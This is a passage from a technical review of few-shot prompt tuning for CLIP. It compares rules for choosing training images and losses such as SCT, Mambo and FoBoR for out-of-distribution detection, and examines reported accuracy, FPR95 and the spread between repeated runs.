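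Guo and colleagues attribute these differences to the training images. The 3.60% may partly reflect a failed training run. Safaei and Patel (2024), in *Active Learning for Vision-Language Models*, measured 24.9% on the same dataset for CLIP without tuning, and tuning on 200 correctly labelled aircraft photographs seems unlikely to destroy most of that ability. Guo and colleagues trained for ten passes in batches of 32, or 60 to 70 updates, which leaves little time to recover from a few bad ones. Retraining on the same 200 images with new seeds would show whether the images caused the low score. The other two runs differ by only 0.7 points.

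They then compared random choice with four rules, each of which gives every candidate image a score:

- The entropy rule computes $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ from the untuned model's class probabilities and picks the highest values.
- The margin rule subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest and picks the smallest differences.
- The centroid rule averages the image vectors of each class and picks the images closest to that average.
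- The noise rule adds random Gaussian noise to the pixels, makes tens of noisy copies of each image, and picks the images whose vectors move furthest from the original on average.

The noise rule is based on the assumption that noise changes an image's CLIP vector less if that kind of image was common in the encoder's training data. An image whose vector moves a lot should then be unfamiliar and worth labelling. But it could also just be dark or low in contrast, so that the noise hides more of it.

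Guo and colleagues tested the rules on eleven datasets with 1 to 16 shots and three seeds. They used CoOp, MaPLe (which trains prompts for both the image and text encoders), and a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on frozen image vectors). They present the main results as charts without exact numbers.

With CoOp, the noise rule gave the highest average accuracy. Random choice came second, and the centroid rule did about as well. With MaPLe and the linear probe, the centroid rule was best, and the noise rule did about as well as random choice. The centroid rule was also the only one with which the linear probe matched or beat the untuned model at one or two shots. The entropy and margin rules did clearly worse than random choice with all three learners. On ImageNet with CoOp, both gave lower accuracy than the untuned model.

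Guo and colleagues conclude that both of their rules, centroid and noise, significantly outperform random choice, but in their results each rule had a clear advantage only with some learners. They suggest that the noise rule works well with MaPLe when a dataset's images resemble one another. The average similarity was about 76% on the six datasets where the rule worked well and 71% on the four where it did not. Individual datasets ranged from 58% to 92%, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

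Another drawback of the centroid rule is that it needs class averages, which Guo and colleagues computed from labelled validation images. A team with enough labelled images to estimate those averages could simply train on them. Even the other three rules require some knowledge of the classes if the team wants exactly two or sixteen images of each, because it must identify the heron images, for example, before ranking them.

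### Repairing the uncertainty rules

Guo and colleagues think the uncertainty rules fail because the untuned model's probabilities are unreliable, so the rules pick outliers. They recommend choosing images without using the model's predictions. Safaei and Patel show that predictions can be useful after some corrections, so this advice is too strong.

The CEC method first corrects for CLIP's tendency to predict some classes too readily. For each class, it averages the probabilities of the ten highest-scoring images and divides every image's probability for that class by this average. It then rescales each image's results to sum to 1 and computes their entropy. Next, it adds the entropy of the image's nearest neighbours, so that an odd image surrounded by clear ones ranks lower. Finally, it groups the images into as many clusters as there are images to label, giving uncertain images more weight,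 and picks the image closest to each cluster's centre.

Safaei and Patel tested CEC with CoOp on six datasets, labelling 1% of the training images at a time:

| Share labelled | Random | Entropy | CEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.1 | 53.3 | 60.2 |
| 2% | 62.1 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| 5% | 69.2 | 66.9 | 71.8 |

*Average accuracy in per cent over six datasets and three seeds, from Safaei and Patel. The untuned model reaches 55.7%.*

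Plain entropy again did worse than random choice, by 2.3 to 3.8 points, while CEC did better by 2.6 to 3.4. Part of CEC's lead may come from tuning, because Safaei and Patel searched for the best values of two of its settings on each dataset, which a team without extra labels could not do.

*Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) also corrects the model's uncertainty estimates before using them to choose images for prompt learning. On four datasets, its selection rules led to higher accuracy than other uncertainty rules that use similar compute. The largest gain was 3.21%, on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The paper calls EuroSAT "out-of-distribution" because satellite images are unlike most of CLIP's training data. Every test image still belongs to a listed class, so the experiments measure classification rather than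 out-of-distribution detection.

### Active learning for prompts

CEC is an active learning method, in which a program picks some unlabelled images, people label them, and the model trains on them before the program picks more. At the start, the program does not know which class any image belongs to, so the problem differs from choosing sixteen images from a folder known to contain only herons. Flowers102 has 102 classes and about 4,000 training images, so labelling 1% of the images gives about 40 labels and leaves most classes without any. A selection rule can then help just by covering more classes.

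Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Active Prompt Learning with Vision-Language Model Priors*, address this with clustering. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. The program describes each image by two vectors joined end to end. The first is CLIP's image vector. The second is an average of the class text vectors, weighted by how probable the model considers each class.
2. It groups these descriptions into clusters. In the first round there are as many clusters as labels to spend, and it picks the image nearest the centre of each. Later rounds use more clusters and favour large ones that contain no labelled image yet.
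3. From the second round on, it checks whether each picked image needs a human label. If the model's confidence in its predicted class is at least as high as its average confidence on labelled images of that class, the program uses the prediction as the label. Otherwise it asks a person. Kim and colleagues call this selective querying.
4. It restarts the prompt from random vectors and trains it on everything labelled so far.

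The text part of the description helps the clusters follow the classes. Clustering image vectors alone can group photographs by similarities other than class, such as their setting. On the Waterbirds dataset, adding the text part raised agreement between clusters and classes from 12.7% to 37.6%, on a scale where random grouping scores about zero.

Kim and colleagues ran eight rounds on seven datasets, with a budget of one label per class in each round. After the first round, their method was 19.5 points more accurate than the competing methods, which all started from random images. It also beat them when they had three times as many labels. Selective querying saved 17.6% of the labels.

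Not all of the 19.5 points come from better images. The method averages a shared prompt with separate prompts for each class, while its competitors used only separate prompts. It also covers the classes better than a random sample does. Another experiment removes the second advantage by giving every class one random image:

| First-round training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random image of each class | 48.10 ± 0.41 |
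| Clusters from image vectors alone | 52.72 ± 0.37 |
| Clusters from image and text vectors | 55.92 ± 0.38 |
| The same, using the true label for the text part | 58.27 ± 0.43 |

*Average accuracy in per cent over seven datasets, from Kim and colleagues.*

With known labels, choosing the image for each class instead of picking it at random improved CoOp by 10.2 points. The same change improved three other prompt-learning methods, MaPLe, PromptSRC and ProMetaR, by 4.0, 2.2 and 3.1 points. CoOp might have gained more because it used a separate prompt for each class, which lacks the averaging over classes that its usual shared context provides.

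*Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning* (2026) replaces Kim and colleagues' clustering step with one that transfers knowledge from other pretrained models. Within each cluster, it picks the images with the highest confidence, whereas an uncertainty rule would pick those with the lowest. This improved accuracy on six of eight datasets.

### Choosing images by their predicted probabilities

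*PCoreSet* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses active learning to train a small image classifier, the student, with a vision-language model as its teacher. The student learns from human labels and from the teacher's predicted probabilities for all the images, labelled or not. The paper tests another way of using predictions to choose which images to label, though its task is different from prompt learning.

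PCoreSet selects images whose class probabilities differ from those of every labelled image. Suppose the labelled images are a heron, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for heron, tractor and violin, and a tractor, with 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. An uncertain candidate with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 is at a distance of 0.61 from the heron, its nearest labelled neighbour. A fairly clear violin with 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 is 1.10 from both. PCoreSet would pick the violin, whereas an entropy rule would pick the uncertain image.

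Each round adds one label per class on average. Kang and colleagues ran sixteen rounds on ten datasets and eight on ImageNet, where they reduced the pool to 100,000 images:

| Training | Rule | Ten datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Random | 63.10 ± 4.33 | 33.36 ± 0.45 |
| Labels only | PCoreSet | 64.94 ± 3.25 | 33.41 ± 0.41 |
| Labels and untuned teacher | Random | 76.31 ± 0.88 | 60.69 ± 0.16 |
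| Labels and untuned teacher | PCoreSet | 77.44 ± 0.84 | 61.16 ± 0.14 |

*Accuracy in per cent after the last round, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds, from Kang and colleagues.*

PCoreSet beat random choice by 1.13 points on the ten datasets and by 0.47 on ImageNet when a teacher was used, but it had no clear advantage without one. Using a teacher helped far more than any selection rule, adding 27 points on ImageNet with randomly chosen images. In the first two rounds, the ones a few-shot team would use, PCoreSet was slightly worse than some other rules. Kang and colleagues suggest that there are too few labels at that stage to correct the teacher's mistakes.

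The researchers also tuned the teacher on the labelled images. The tuned teacher was more accurate with images chosen by PCoreSet than with images chosen by competing rules, even though PCoreSet chose them to suit the student. This setup is a little closer to prompt learning because the teacher is a version of CLIP adapted with a few labels, but the experiment again measured only accuracy.

### The advantage fades with more shots

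*Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning* (Pecher, Srba and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 selection rules on six text and eight image datasets. Three of the learners it tested train by gradient descent on a few labelled examples, as CoOp does, and for these three, most rules did no better than the usual random choice. The paper did not test CLIP prompts.

They then combined rules in a method called ACSESS, which scales each rule's scores to between 0 and 1 and ranks the examples by a weighted sum. ACSESS runs three searches to decide which rules to include, and keeps only those that all three select. The first search adds rules while accuracy improves, the second starts with all the rules and removes them one at a time, and the third tries 150 random combinations and fits a regression to the results. For the gradient-trained learners, ACSESS raised accuracy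 by up to 1.8 points on average.

With one shot, ACSESS was up to 7 points more accurate than random choice for these learners, but the advantage had disappeared by 30 to 40 shots. Prompt tuning typically uses one to sixteen images per class, so selection can help, but it might add little at the upper end of that range. In Safaei and Patel's experiments with MaPLe, CEC's lead over random choice similarly fell from 4.6 points at a 1% budget to 1.9 points at 5%.

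For the gradient-trained learners, ACSESS was as accurate when choosing from twenty candidate images per class as when choosing from the full set of up to 200. But the candidates must be labelled, because many of the rules use the labels, and the three searches need further labelled examples to measure accuracy. Pecher and colleagues note that a team with no labelled data could use only the uncertainty rules, which did worse than random choice for CoOp.

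### Are chosen images also steadier?

Two teams that apply the same fixed rule to the same pool will label the same images, so the choice of images can't make their results differ. If the random draw of images caused most of the spread in CoOp's results, a fixed rule should make repeated runs much more similar. Some of the accuracy experiments allow a rough check of this prediction.

In Safaei and Patel's experiments with CoOp, the average spread over six datasets and three budgets was 1.7 points with random images, 1.3 with CEC and 2.3 with entropy. At the 1% budget, entropy selection ranks the pool with the untuned model, so it should pick the same images under every seed. Every prompt also starts from "a photo of a", so the remaining differences should come mostly from batch order and any random cropping of the images. Yet the average spread with entropy at this budget was 2.9 points,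 compared with 1.7 for random images.

This suggests that much of the variation in CoOp's accuracy comes from something other than which images were drawn. This holds only if the seeds did not also change the pool. Uncertain images may also make training less stable than ordinary ones do, and each spread comes from only three runs.

Kim and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Carefully chosen images raised average accuracy by ten points over one random image of each class, but the spread was nearly the same, at 0.43 points for the chosen images and 0.41 for the random ones. Better images can evidently improve the average without making the results steadier. Whether this is also true of FPR95 is unknown.

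### One score for selection and detection

Uncertainty rules and OOD detectors pick out similar images. The rowing boat from the earlier example has almost equal similarities to heron, tractor and violin, so its MCM score is low and its entropy is high. The detector therefore rejects it, and an entropy rule would select it for a person to label.

Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Approach Towards Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a single score for both tasks, called SISOM. It compares an image with labelled images inside the network, using activations from several layers weighted by their influence on the output. The score is the ratio

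$$r = \frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}}}$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the distance to the nearest labelled image of the class the network predicts, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the distance to the nearest labelled image of any other class. If a clear heron lies at a distance of 2 from another heron and 8 from the nearest tractor, its ratio is 0.25. If the boat lies at 6 from a heron and 7 from a tractor, its ratio is 0.86. During training, SISOM picks the images with the highest ratios for labelling. After training, it treats a high ratio as a sign that an image is OOD.

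For active learning, Schmidt and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. SISOM trailed other selection rules in the early rounds but reached the highest accuracy on all three datasets by the last ones. They think that early on, the network had not separated the classes well enough for the distances to be useful. Their smallest starting set had 1,000 labelled images for ten classes, or 100 per class, so SISOM trailed even with far more than sixteen images per class.

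For detection, a version that also uses the network's output had the best AUROC on OOD images close to the ID classes, both with CIFAR-10 as ID (91.76%) and with ImageNet as ID (78.59%). On more distant OOD images with ImageNet as ID, its AUROC was 89.04%, lower than the best method's 95.74%.

Schmidt and colleagues tested SISOM separately for choosing images to label and for detecting OOD images. They ran the detection experiments on networks trained on the ordinary full training sets. They did not measure how well a network detects OOD images after training on the images SISOM picked, which a team choosing images to label would need to know.

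Their comparisons also show that a score that detects OOD images well can still be poor for selecting training images. NAC, an OOD detector based on neuron activations, came close to SISOM at detection on CIFAR-10, but selecting training images with it worked no better than selecting them at random.

Another risk of a shared score is that it will tend to pick images from outside the class list if the pool contains any. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing small training sets, warns that mislabelled or anomalous images can dominate selection scores and drastically reduce performance, and recommends filtering them out first. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, by contrast, finding OOD images was useful because the annotators could mark them as OOD and the detector could train on them. A team using plain CoOp would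 have to discard these images and lose part of its labelling budget.

### Would more accurate also mean better at detection?

Accuracy and detection do not always improve together, so the accuracy experiments are not enough to recommend a selection rule. At sixteen shots, LoCoOp was slightly less accurate than CoOp on ImageNet (71.7% compared with 72.1%) but better at detection. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that typical prompt-learning methods, which train for accuracy, do not necessarily get better at recognising OOD images. In its experiments, adding a loss that pushes artificial negative examples away from the class prompts lowered FPR95 by 4.48 points.

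These comparisons change the loss but keep the same kind of training images. The CIFAR experiments of Zhu and colleagues changed the images instead, and they also found that atypical images led to better classification but worse detection than typical images.

Kim and colleagues also tested their chosen images on new classes, which were not used in training. Over nine datasets, accuracy on these classes was 63.7%, compared with 58.9% after training on random images. This suggests that the chosen images did not tie the prompt too closely to the training classes. But the model was given the names of the new classes to choose from, whereas an OOD detector has to reject an image without being given the name of what it shows.

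If the background argument is right, the centroid rule could make detectors more alike without making them better. Images close to the class average should have backgrounds close to the average background, so two teams that both use the rule should end up with similar text vectors. But the average background would still influence those vectors, so both teams' detectors may still accept the boat on the lake.

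Typical images could still help LoCoOp, because its surrogate OOD features should then contain fewer parts of herons. But the training set would include fewer chicks, birds in flight and birds half hidden by reeds, so the model might give such images lower scores.

A hypothetical example shows how these two effects could balance. Suppose 80 of 100 heron test images are standard views that always score above 60 on some scale, and 20 are unusual views with scores spread evenly over a lower range. To accept 95 of the 100, the threshold must be set just above the scores of the five lowest-scoring unusual views. Suppose also that the OOD images' scores are spread evenly over a range, and that cleaner surrogates lower all of them by 5 points.

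| Training images | Unusual herons | Threshold | OOD images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 to 60 | 45 | 10 to 60 | 30% | 96.0% |
| Typical, unusual herons lose 3 points | 37 to 57 | 42 | 5 to 55 | 26% | 96.8% |
| Typical, unusual herons lose 8 points | 32 to 52 | 37 | 5 to 55 | 36% | 94.8% |

*Invented scores, not measurements.*

In this example, training on typical images improves detection only if it lowers the scores of unusual herons less than those of OOD images. Accuracy might be the same in all three rows, because a heron with a lower score can still resemble "heron" more than any other class. Comparing the training sets by accuracy could therefore miss the ten-point difference in FPR95.

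In Yu and colleagues' experiment, LoCoOp detected out-of-distribution images better after training on images that were easy for an earlier model than on images that were hard for it. This suggests that cleaner surrogates can outweigh the narrower range of views. But most photographs in a random set are already fairly ordinary, so choosing typical images instead may improve the surrogates only a little and still lose the unusual views.

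The noise rule gave CoOp its highest accuracy in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but it could have the opposite problem with LoCoOp. If the images whose vectors move most under noise show small, blurred or partly hidden objects, LoCoOp will more often mistake pieces of those objects for background, and its out-of-distribution detection could be poor as a result. One could test this directly by training LoCoOp on images chosen by the noise rule, by the centroid rule and at random, and reporting FPR95 and accuracy for each.

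## Training losses that limit the influence of misleading images

A team that cannot choose its photographs can still change how much each one influences training. A loss that does this could lower the average FPR95, or it could reduce the spread between runs and so bring the two teams' FPR95 closer together. Lowering both teams' FPR95 by three points, for example, would improve both detectors but leave the gap between them unchanged.

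### Weighting photographs by confidence

In LoCoOp, the surrogate OOD features contain more of the labelled object when the model is unsure about a photograph. To counter this, Yu and colleagues developed Self-Calibrated Tuning, or SCT. It weights both parts of LoCoOp's loss using p, the probability that the model currently gives to the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCT}} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}$$

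Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss, −log p. As the model grows more confident about a photograph, weight moves from classification to OOD regularisation.

| | Clear heron, p = 0.9 | Heron in fog, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss, −log p | 0.105 | 1.609 |
| Its weight, 1 − p | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted classification loss | 0.011 | 1.288 |
| Weight of the OOD regularisation | 0.9λ | 0.2λ |

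The background of the clear photograph counts 4.5 times as much as that of the foggy one, which is what Yu and colleagues wanted. But the foggy photograph also gains influence through its label. A photograph's pull on its class's text vector is already proportional to 1 − p, so the extra weight roughly squares that factor. The foggy heron pulls 64 times as hard as the clear one, compared with 8 times in LoCoOp. (The figure is 46 if the program also differentiates through the weight, as the printed algorithm implies.)

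This could make training depend more on which hard photographs a team happens to have. In the earlier example of sixteen photographs, two had a factor of 0.8 and fourteen had a factor of 0.02. When those factors are squared, the average is about as noisy as an average over the two hard photographs alone.

Wrong labels are a particular risk because SCT weights mislabelled photographs in the same way as difficult ones. A clear heron labelled "tractor" has a p close to 0, so SCT ignores its background regions but gives its wrong label full weight, which is more than most correctly labelled photographs get.

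The classification half of SCT is a form of focal loss, a standard way to emphasise hard examples. In an appendix comparing the two, Yu and colleagues write that SCT uses uncertain images more for OOD regularisation, but their formula gives these images less weight in that regularisation.

### SCT's effect on the average

On the standard ImageNet test, SCT lowered LoCoOp's average FPR95 from 34.94% to 31.09% with one shot and from 29.47% to 26.47% with sixteen. AUROC rose by about 0.3 points in both cases, and classification accuracy changed by less than half a point. Almost two thirds of the one-shot improvement in FPR95 came from iNaturalist, where it fell from 28.81% to 19.16%. The untuned model with the same GL-MCM score still did better on iNaturalist, at 15.16%.

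If unreliable surrogates caused the damage, the weight on the regularisation should matter most. Yu and colleagues tested each weight separately:

| Weights applied | 1 shot | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|
| None (LoCoOp) | 34.94 | 29.47 |
| Classification only, by 1 − p | 31.14 | 29.30 |
| OOD regularisation only, by p | 31.90 | 28.94 |
| Both (SCT) | 31.09 | 26.47 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent.*

At one shot, weighting only the classification loss gave 99% of the gain, although it does not reduce the influence of bad surrogates. Limiting their influence was therefore not necessary for the one-shot improvement. At sixteen shots, neither weight helped much alone, and most of the gain required both.

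Another explanation is that LoCoOp fits its most confident photographs too closely. SCT's weight of 1 − p nearly removes the classification loss for these photographs, and Yu and colleagues found that SCT's confidence matched its accuracy better than LoCoOp's at every number of shots. They argue that this makes the extracted background more reliable, so their account could still hold indirectly despite the one-shot result. Another possibility is that the weight changes the balance between the two losses. For a photograph with p = 0.9, it divides the classification loss by ten, which has much the same effect as multiplying λ by ten.

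The exact formula for the weights seems unimportant. At sixteen shots, Yu and colleagues tried raising both weights to the fourth power, which cuts the classification weight of the clear heron from 0.1 to 0.0001. FPR95 was 27.10%, close to the plain version's 26.47%. Two other formulas gave 27.06% and 27.34%.

Yu and colleagues used easy and hard image sets to show LoCoOp's weakness, but they do not report training SCT on the same sets. Doing so would test more directly whether the weights protect against misleading photographs. If they do, the gap in out-of-distribution detection between the two sets should be smaller with SCT than with LoCoOp.

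Three later papers reran both methods while testing newer losses: *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sayem and Ibrahim, 2025).

| Experiments | Shots | LoCoOp | SCT | Change in average |
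|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1 | 34.94 ± 0.65 | 31.09 ± 0.48 | −3.85 |
| *Background Prompt* | 1 | 32.27 ± 2.50 | 33.56 ± 4.25 | +1.29 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 35.45 ± 2.16 | 38.65 ± 2.49 | +3.20 |
| Yu and colleagues | 16 | 29.47 ± 0.29 | 26.47 ± 0.39 | −3.00 |
| *Background Prompt* | 16 | 29.01 ± 1.48 | 27.78 ± 1.56 | −1.23 |
| Li and colleagues | 16 | 30.60 ± 1.58 | 29.25 ± 1.39 | −1.35 |
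| Sayem and Ibrahim | 16 | 30.02 | 28.23 | −1.79 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent, with the spread over repeated runs.*

At sixteen shots, SCT beat LoCoOp in all four sets of experiments, though by less in the reruns than in the original. At one shot, where a misleading photograph should matter most, SCT did worse than LoCoOp in both reruns. The two papers that report those reruns share four authors, so they may also share code and settings. The reruns leave SCT's one-shot gain in doubt, but the spreads are too large for either result to show that SCT is harmful.

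### SCT's effect on the spread

In the one-shot experiments of Yu and colleagues, adding SCT's weights to LoCoOp cut the spread on iNaturalist from 2.78 to 1.15 points but raised it on SUN from 0.53 to 1.91, on Places from 0.62 to 1.14, and on Textures from 0.42 to 1.38.

The reruns in *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* gave a very different result for iNaturalist. One-shot SCT had an FPR95 of 21.37% with a spread of 11.25 points, while LoCoOp's spread was 4.10 points. If there were three SCT runs, two near 15% and one near 34% would produce those figures. A team that did only the bad run would have a detector that wrongly accepts more than twice as many iNaturalist images as a detector from either of the other two.

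In eight comparisons at one to sixteen shots, the spread of the average was smaller with SCT than with LoCoOp in three and larger in five. These comparisons exclude Sayem and Ibrahim, whose spreads need a separate caution. The results give no reason to expect SCT to reduce the spread, but spreads estimated from a few runs are too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Yu and colleagues also added SCT's weights to ID-like, which builds its outliers from random crops. On Textures at one shot, the standard deviation of FPR95 fell from 13.39 to 1.99 points, while the average worsened from 38.34% to 43.57%. If results were normally distributed with these averages and standard deviations, plain ID-like would do better in about 65% of paired runs. But it would also have a 19% chance of accepting more than half of the Textures images as in-distribution, compared with less than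 0.1% for the weighted version. A team that can train only once might therefore reasonably choose the weighted version despite its worse average.

That choice depends on a reduction in spread that may be partly due to chance. At sixteen shots, the same change lowered ID-like's FPR95 on SUN from 38.93% to 33.98% but raised its spread from 0.10 to 2.30 points, a larger factor than that of the reduction. Averaged over the four collections, the weights improved ID-like's FPR95 by 1.6 points at one shot and 6 points at sixteen, but slightly lowered its AUROC both times.

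### A learned description of the background

SCT changes how much a photograph's background counts, but still finds that background with LoCoOp's fixed rank cut-off. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces Mambo, a method that replaces the cut-off. Mambo learns a second prompt of 64 vectors with no class name, which CLIP's text encoder turns into a single "background" vector. A region's first background score $s_r$ is its similarity to that vector.

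Mambo then corrects this score using the labelled class:

$$s_r \leftarrow s_r\left[(1-p) + p\,\Delta_r\right]$$

$\Delta_r$ is 0 for the region that looks most like the labelled class and 1 for the region that looks least like it. In the clear heron photograph, the most heron-like patch keeps 10% of its background score, and the least heron-like patch keeps all of its own. In the foggy photograph, the most heron-like patch keeps 80%, because the model recognises herons less reliably there.

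Finally, each photograph gets its own threshold. Mambo treats a region as background if its score exceeds

$$\theta = \bar{s} - \alpha\,(2p-1)\,\sigma_s$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that photograph, and α is 1. The threshold is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean for the clear heron and 0.6 above it for the foggy one. If the scores were normally distributed, Mambo would select about 154 of 196 regions in the clear photograph and 54 in the foggy one. It then trains on them with SCT's loss.

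Taking fewer regions from photographs that the model classifies with low confidence addresses the problem that Yu and colleagues identified. But the threshold is relative to each photograph, so one classified with high confidence always supplies many regions. At p = 0.9, at least 39% of the regions lie above the threshold, whatever the distribution of the scores. A sharp close-up filled by the heron would probably have a high p, so much of the heron would count as background. LoCoOp's rule can exclude such a photograph entirely.

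The printed formulas also do not show how the background prompt is trained. The prompt affects the training loss only through the choice of regions, and a yes-or-no choice passes no gradient back.

In the original experiments, Mambo's FPR95 at one shot was 30.38% with a spread of 0.48 points, compared with 32.27% and 2.50 points for LoCoOp. At sixteen shots, it was 25.31% with a spread of 0.30 points, compared with 29.01% and 1.48 points. Part of the improvement in average FPR95 may come from Mambo's score, which also uses the background vector and averages the ten best-matching regions.

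At sixteen shots, the corrected scores alone lowered FPR95 from 27.55% to 27.06%, and the per-image threshold alone lowered it to 27.44%. Both reductions are smaller than the spreads of 0.7 to 0.9 points, and only using the corrected scores and the threshold together made a clear difference.

Mambo's original results suggested that it improved both the average and the spread, but reruns by Li and colleagues do not support the improvement in spread. At one shot, they measured an average of 35.11% with a spread of 2.38 points. That average is almost five points worse than the original and about the same as their LoCoOp result. At sixteen shots, they measured an average of 27.12% with a spread of 1.47 points. The average was still 3.5 points better than LoCoOp's, but the spread was no longer much smaller. A difference in scoring could explain part of the gap between the original and rerun averages.

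Even the original figures are less stable than they look. At four shots, Mambo's average FPR95 had a spread of 0.07 points, while its spreads on iNaturalist and Textures were 2.41 and 3.16. If the errors on the four collections had been independent, the average would have had a spread of about 1 point, so the errors happened to cancel. With 100 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, Mambo had a better average than LoCoOp, 14.63% against 16.48%, but more than twice the spread, 2.10 points against 0.90.

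### Treating regions of one photograph differently

LoCoOp, SCT and Mambo give all background regions of a photograph the same weight. Li and colleagues argue that some backgrounds mislead more than others. By this argument, grass that appears behind most dogs needs a stronger correction than an airport that appears behind only one dog.

Their method, FoBoR, estimates this from CLIP's own attention, the weights that the image encoder uses when it combines regions. Let $r_j$ be the share of attention that links background region j to the whole-image vector. The region's weight and the background loss are

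$$w_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5\,p\,r_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = -\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} w_j\, H(p_j)$$

where J is the set of background regions, $p_j$ holds the class probabilities of region j and H is the entropy, as in LoCoOp.

The weights probably vary much less than the idea suggests. With 100 background regions receiving equal attention, each has $r_j$ = 0.01 and, at p = 0.9, a weight of 0.511. A region with ten times as much attention gets 0.611. Unless attention is very concentrated, the formula mostly halves the regularisation. A control run with uniform weights of 0.5 would show how much the differences between regions contribute. Li and colleagues describe the problem in terms of how often a background occurs with a class, which attention within one photograph does not measure.

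A second loss deals with parts of the object that resemble other classes. For a heron photograph, FoBoR picks the two classes most easily confused with "heron", say crane and stork, and the three foreground regions that most resemble them, perhaps on the legs and neck. It then trains the model to be undecided between heron and the other class in those regions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fore}}$$

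$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}$ is the classification loss of the method to which FoBoR is added. Li and colleagues added FoBoR to LoCoOp, SCT, Mambo and FA. FA is a prompt-learning method that does not split images into foreground and background.

| Method | 1 shot | 1 shot, with FoBoR | 16 shots | 16 shots, with FoBoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 35.45 ± 2.16 | 33.84 ± 1.34 | 30.60 ± 1.58 | 28.16 ± 0.86 |
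| SCT | 38.65 ± 2.49 | 34.73 ± 2.70 | 29.25 ± 1.39 | 27.31 ± 0.87 |
| Mambo | 35.11 ± 2.38 | 31.48 ± 1.35 | 27.12 ± 1.47 | 26.02 ± 0.75 |
| FA | 29.91 ± 1.63 | 28.79 ± 1.65 | 27.31 ± 0.64 | 26.11 ± 1.61 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent over three runs, from* Li and colleagues.

The average improved in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 3.9 points. The spread fell in five, by a factor of about 1.6 to 2, and rose in the other three. This is the most consistent sign of steadier results among these losses, but three runs are too few to establish reductions of that size. The gains also differ between OOD collections. At one shot, FoBoR worsened LoCoOp's FPR95 by five points on iNaturalist but improved it on the other three collections.

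Tests of the two losses separately suggest that the spreads are unreliable. With LoCoOp at one shot, the spread was 0.29 points with the background loss alone and 0.08 with the foreground loss alone, but 1.34 with both. Since each loss alone almost eliminated the variation, these differences are more likely due to chance than to an effect of combining the losses. At sixteen shots, the background loss alone lowered average FPR95 from 30.60% to 28.07%, and adding the foreground loss brought no further improvement (28.16%).

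When Li and colleagues replaced attention-based weights with weights from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight influential parts of an image, FPR95 rose to 41.75% with a spread of 10.67 points. A badly chosen weighting can therefore make both the average and the spread far worse than no weighting.

### Separating foreground and background by direction

The losses above act on class probabilities. SubCoOp, the method of Sayem and Ibrahim, also acts on the directions of the region vectors. Its sixteen context vectors span a 16-dimensional subspace of CLIP's 512 dimensions, and any region vector f splits into a part inside that subspace, $f_{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $f_{\perp}$. Two new terms push foreground regions into the subspace and background regions out of it:

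$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fore}} = \sum_{r \notin J} \frac{\lVert f_{r,\perp}\rVert}{\lVert f_r\rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = \sum_{r \in J} \frac{\lVert f_{r,\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert f_r\rVert}$$

The image encoder is frozen, so the region vectors stay where they are and the subspace has to turn. SubCoOp adds both terms to LoCoOp's entropy term and uses SCT's weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + p\left(\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fore}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}\right)$$

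A vector in a random direction would have a component inside the subspace about 18% as long as the vector itself, and a component outside it about 98% as long. The background term is therefore nearly satisfied at the start of training, while the foreground term requires a much larger change. This is consistent with the sixteen-shot tests, where adding the foreground term alone to SCT lowered average FPR95 from 28.23% to 26.89%, and adding the background term alone lowered it to 27.33%. Adding both lowered it to 25.47%.

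It is less clear why the subspace should have this meaning. The context vectors replace word embeddings at the text encoder's input, while the region vectors lie in the output space shared by CLIP's encoders. Both have 512 dimensions in ViT-B/16, but CLIP's training gives no reason for the same direction to mean the same thing in both spaces. The loss has to create that correspondence while the context vectors also serve as the prompt.

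The two terms improved the average of every method that Sayem and Ibrahim added them to:

| Method | Without the terms | With the terms |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 30.92 ± 1.97 | 28.81 ± 1.57 |
| LoCoOp | 30.02 ± 1.70 | 27.72 ± 2.15 |
| SCT | 28.23 ± 1.12 | 25.47 ± 1.46 |
| OSPCoOp | 25.54 ± 1.06 | 24.66 ± 1.13 |

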